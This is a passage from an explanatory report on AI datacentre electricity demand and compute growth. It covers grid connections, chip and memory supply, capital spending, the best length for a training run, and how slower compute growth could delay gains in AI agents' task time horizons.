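Counting chips gives a lower figure. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025. If that number tripled during the year, as the number of chips sold did, the average was a little under 10 million. At 1.47 kilowatts each, as in the worked example at the start, they would have used about 125 TWh running at full power all year, or 26% of the datacentre total.

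Both methods are imprecise because AI-focused sites contain other equipment, some AI runs in ordinary datacentres, and the power per H100-equivalent depends on the age of the chips. A reasonable estimate of the share for 2025 is between a quarter and two fifths.

### How forecasters make projections

A forecaster can calculate annual electricity use by multiplying the number of servers by the average power each one draws, the PUE, and the 8,760 hours in a year. To project future use, the forecaster estimates how many servers companies will buy and retire, how much power the new ones will need, and how busy they will be. Small errors in these estimates multiply together over five years.

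Another approach is to add up the sites that companies are building or planning. The IEA uses satellite images to track construction of the largest AI sites, and found that their capacity had more than tripled in 18 months. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the November outlook lists 93 large sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. Running at full load all year, these sites would use 438 TWh, most of the increase in datacentre electricity use that the IEA expects by 2030.

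Planned data centers will not all be running at full load in the year a forecast covers. Companies cancel some projects, ask for larger grid connections than they need at first, and fill new buildings with servers gradually. Forecasters have to guess how much of the planned capacity will be working in a given year, and companies disclose little that would help.

The IEA's projection therefore depends heavily on a slowdown. A tripling in five years is growth of about 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. If electricity use at AI-focused sites kept growing by 50% a year from 175 TWh, those sites alone would use about 1,330 TWh in 2030. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) attributes its modest outlook to bottlenecks in the supply of energy and technology, which the agency thinks make faster growth before 2030 less likely. It thinks demand could exceed its projection after 2030 if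 companies and governments invest enough to remove those bottlenecks.

### The largest sites and training runs

The largest known AI datacentre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If all its chips were GB200s, which need about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent with overhead, the site would draw up to 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI describes the largest sites as approaching one gigawatt, so actual demand may be lower. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Hyperion would then need about 3.7 gigawatts with GB200s or 2.3 gigawatts with Rubin chips.

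A single training run needs much less. The 660 GWh estimated earlier for GPT-6 Astra is equivalent to 300 megawatts for three months, or 100 megawatts for nine. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could complete that run in 18 days. In nine months it could do about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, 15 times as much as the highest estimate for any model so far. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will need that much compute in mid-2028, so the power available at one site should not limit them before then.

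Rapid swings in power demand are already a problem. The chips in a training run work in step, so they start and stop drawing power at nearly the same moment. The IEA reports repeated swings of more than half of a site's rated server load within a second. Batteries can smooth these out, and the agency expects datacentres to have 20–25 gigawatts of them by 2030. Power demand is also becoming more concentrated. By 2027, a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the same peak demand as 65 households.

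### Grid connections

Developers can build a gigawatt site in about two years, according to Epoch AI, but expanding the grid to supply it often takes longer. A large new site may need power lines, substations and extra generating capacity, all of which require permits and scarce equipment. The number of applications lengthens the wait. In Britain, 140 proposed datacentres could together need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Network operators cannot plan for all of them and don't know which ones companies will build.

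Some American developers are avoiding the queue for grid connections by generating electricity on site from natural gas. A site without a grid connection needs spare generators to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in load. The IEA calculates that capacity has to exceed demand by 30–70%, so a one-gigawatt site needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of generators. Turbines are also scarce, after orders rose 70% in 2025. About a fifth of the US on-site gas projects that the agency tracks have begun clearing land or building. The IEA expects such plants to supply 15–27 gigawatts of datacentre power worldwide by 2030.

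Data centres that agree to draw less power from the grid when it is under strain could connect sooner, since the network would not need to serve them fully at every peak. The IEA recommends offering faster connections in return for such agreements. Batteries and on-site generators would let data centres reduce their draw without stopping their chips.

### Chips and memory

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers build in stacks and place next to the processor so that the processor can fetch data quickly. Joining the two takes a specialised process called advanced packaging. A shortage of memory or packaging capacity limits the supply of finished chips, however many processors a factory can make. The IEA expects the current memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

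The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. This growth comes from both better chips and more of them. If sales keep growing at that rate, the world's stock of computing power will eventually grow 2.5-fold a year too, far below the fivefold growth of the largest training runs. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, another sign that supply was short.

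### Money

Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly datacentres, and the IEA expects a further 75% rise in 2026. The five companies now invest more than the world does in oil and gas production. Epoch AI estimates that total capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and that it takes up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits. These companies therefore need outside investors, who could become less willing to lend if AI earns less than they hope.

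Chip performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 a year, so spending would have to rise by a factor of 2.7 to 3.1 a year for new computing capacity to quadruple annually. Spending would grow from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $3 trillion in 2028 and $7–9 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

Ordinary forecasts of spending are far lower. Bank of America expects datacentre spending of $1 trillion in 2026 and $2.1 trillion by 2028, according to EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028*. If chips improve at the same rate, the computing power bought would roughly double each year. The IEA expects about $4 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2030, following $565 billion in 2025. That averages $800 billion a year, less than the bank's figure for 2026 alone. Either the agency expects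 spending to level off soon, or it and the bank are counting different things.

Even if spending stayed constant, new chips would outnumber those wearing out for some years, and each year's chips would be better than the last. A financial limit would therefore slow the growth of compute long before stopping it.

### How long a training run should last

Developers have also increased compute by training for longer, but this has an economic limit. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on a certain date and has to decide when to start training it. An early start allows more time, while a late start allows the developer to use better chips and methods. If these improve together at a continuous rate g, a run of t years is worth

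t × e^(−gt)

in compute adjusted for quality. This is highest when t = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold. The rate g is then ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The uncertainty in the inputs gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The formula gives these results for other lengths:

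| Length of run | Value compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

A developer loses little by training for six months or a year instead of nine months, so nine months is roughly the middle of a sensible range. The best length also depends on how fast algorithms improve, which researchers dispute. It is 11.5 months at the 2.1-fold rate from Gundlach and colleagues, and 5.7 months at a sixfold rate.

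The model assumes that a developer cannot use improvements that arrive after training has begun. Epoch AI notes that developers can add newly bought chips during a run, with some engineering effort. If they could also adopt better methods partway through, they would have less reason to stop and start again.

If the trend since 2020 continues, the longest training runs will reach the limit on their length around May 2027, though it could be as late as September 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, including chips at several sites.

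### Compute that the leading developers do not yet use

The leading developers can also increase their compute faster than the world's supply of chips grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, the two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, reaching 36% after two years, 63% after four and 84% after five. Soon after that, their compute could grow only as fast as the total.

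The limit comes sooner if several developers are growing this fast. Epoch AI estimates that the top five already used nearly half of the world's AI compute. At the same relative rate of growth, they would use all of it in about two and a half years.

Companies have begun to redistribute existing compute. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from xAI for up to $15 billion a year. Deals like this give a developer more compute without adding chips to the world's total, so they increase electricity use only if the chips are used more heavily.

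### Forecasts of compute growth and their record

Epoch AI extends existing trends on its dashboard and says that those in training compute, cost and power "appear set to continue through 2030". In a May 2026 analysis, however, it concludes that growth at the leading developers will probably slow within a few years, once they run out of room to expand, unless AI transforms the economy. This conclusion depends on how much investors can afford.

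Growth of fivefold a year until 2030 is hard to believe without much more efficient chips, because of the electricity it would require. Four more years at that rate would take the largest training run from 9.4 × 10^26 to about 5.9 × 10^29 FLOP. On Rubin chips at 40% utilisation, that run would use around 250 TWh, a quarter of what the IEA expects all datacentres to use in 2030. Spread over nine months, that is 39 gigawatts. Chips four times as efficient would reduce the power needed to about 10 gigawatts, still several times what Hyperion is likely to need. If growth were 3.6-fold a year instead, the run would need 10 gigawatts on Rubin chips. The more efficient chips would lower that to between 2 and 3 gigawatts, which is within reach of the largest planned sites.

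Companies' plans suggest that rapid growth will continue for at least another year. OpenAI forecasts internally that its capacity will reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its power capacity would have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025, compared with threefold a year in the previous two years. The plan depends on OpenAI continuing to raise money and its suppliers delivering on time.

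The few forecasts that can be checked have been fairly accurate, though over short periods. Datacentre electricity use grew as much in 2025 as the IEA had projected. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the world's computing capacity to grow about threefold that year, and by November it estimated that capacity had grown 2.6-fold over the previous 12 months. xAI had planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and Epoch AI's latest estimate of its size is slightly higher. These results don't test five-year projections, in which an error in the growth rate has much more time to compound.

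### What slower growth would mean for capabilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much slower growth in compute would delay AI progress. It measures progress by METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

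In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Developers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which need compute too. When compute grows steadily, this gives

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more training compute, λ is how strongly research responds to extra experiments, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth here means the logarithmic rate. If compute slows from fourfold growth a year to twofold, its logarithmic rate halves, and the time horizon takes 14 months to double instead of seven. Going from one-hour tasks to one-month tasks (about 167 working hours) would then take 8.6 years instead of 4.3.

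To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, since models in the same family share nearly the same training methods. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon rose with training compute along roughly straight lines of similar slope. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, or 95% after the researchers adjusted for models whose size and data were out of proportion. The lines flattened slightly at the top, and the researchers do not consider the evidence decisive.

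Under OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model projects that AI agents would complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. This assumes that the growth rate for 2029–2030 continues. Agents would reach an 80% success rate on these tasks seven years later than on the existing trend. The delay is longer for higher reliability because agents are further from that goal, so more of the remaining progress happens after compute growth has slowed.

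These delays depend on the assumption that compute, rather than research labour, limits the search for better algorithms. That assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems that do research improve AI faster and faster without more chips. Kaplan's statement that algorithms have dominated recent progress does not settle whether the assumption is correct, because the experiments behind those algorithms also needed compute.

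The strict link between compute and capabilities already looks doubtful. Epoch AI found that its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, although training compute kept growing at about the same rate. Another new method with as large an effect could offset several years of slower growth in compute, but the model cannot predict whether or when one will come.
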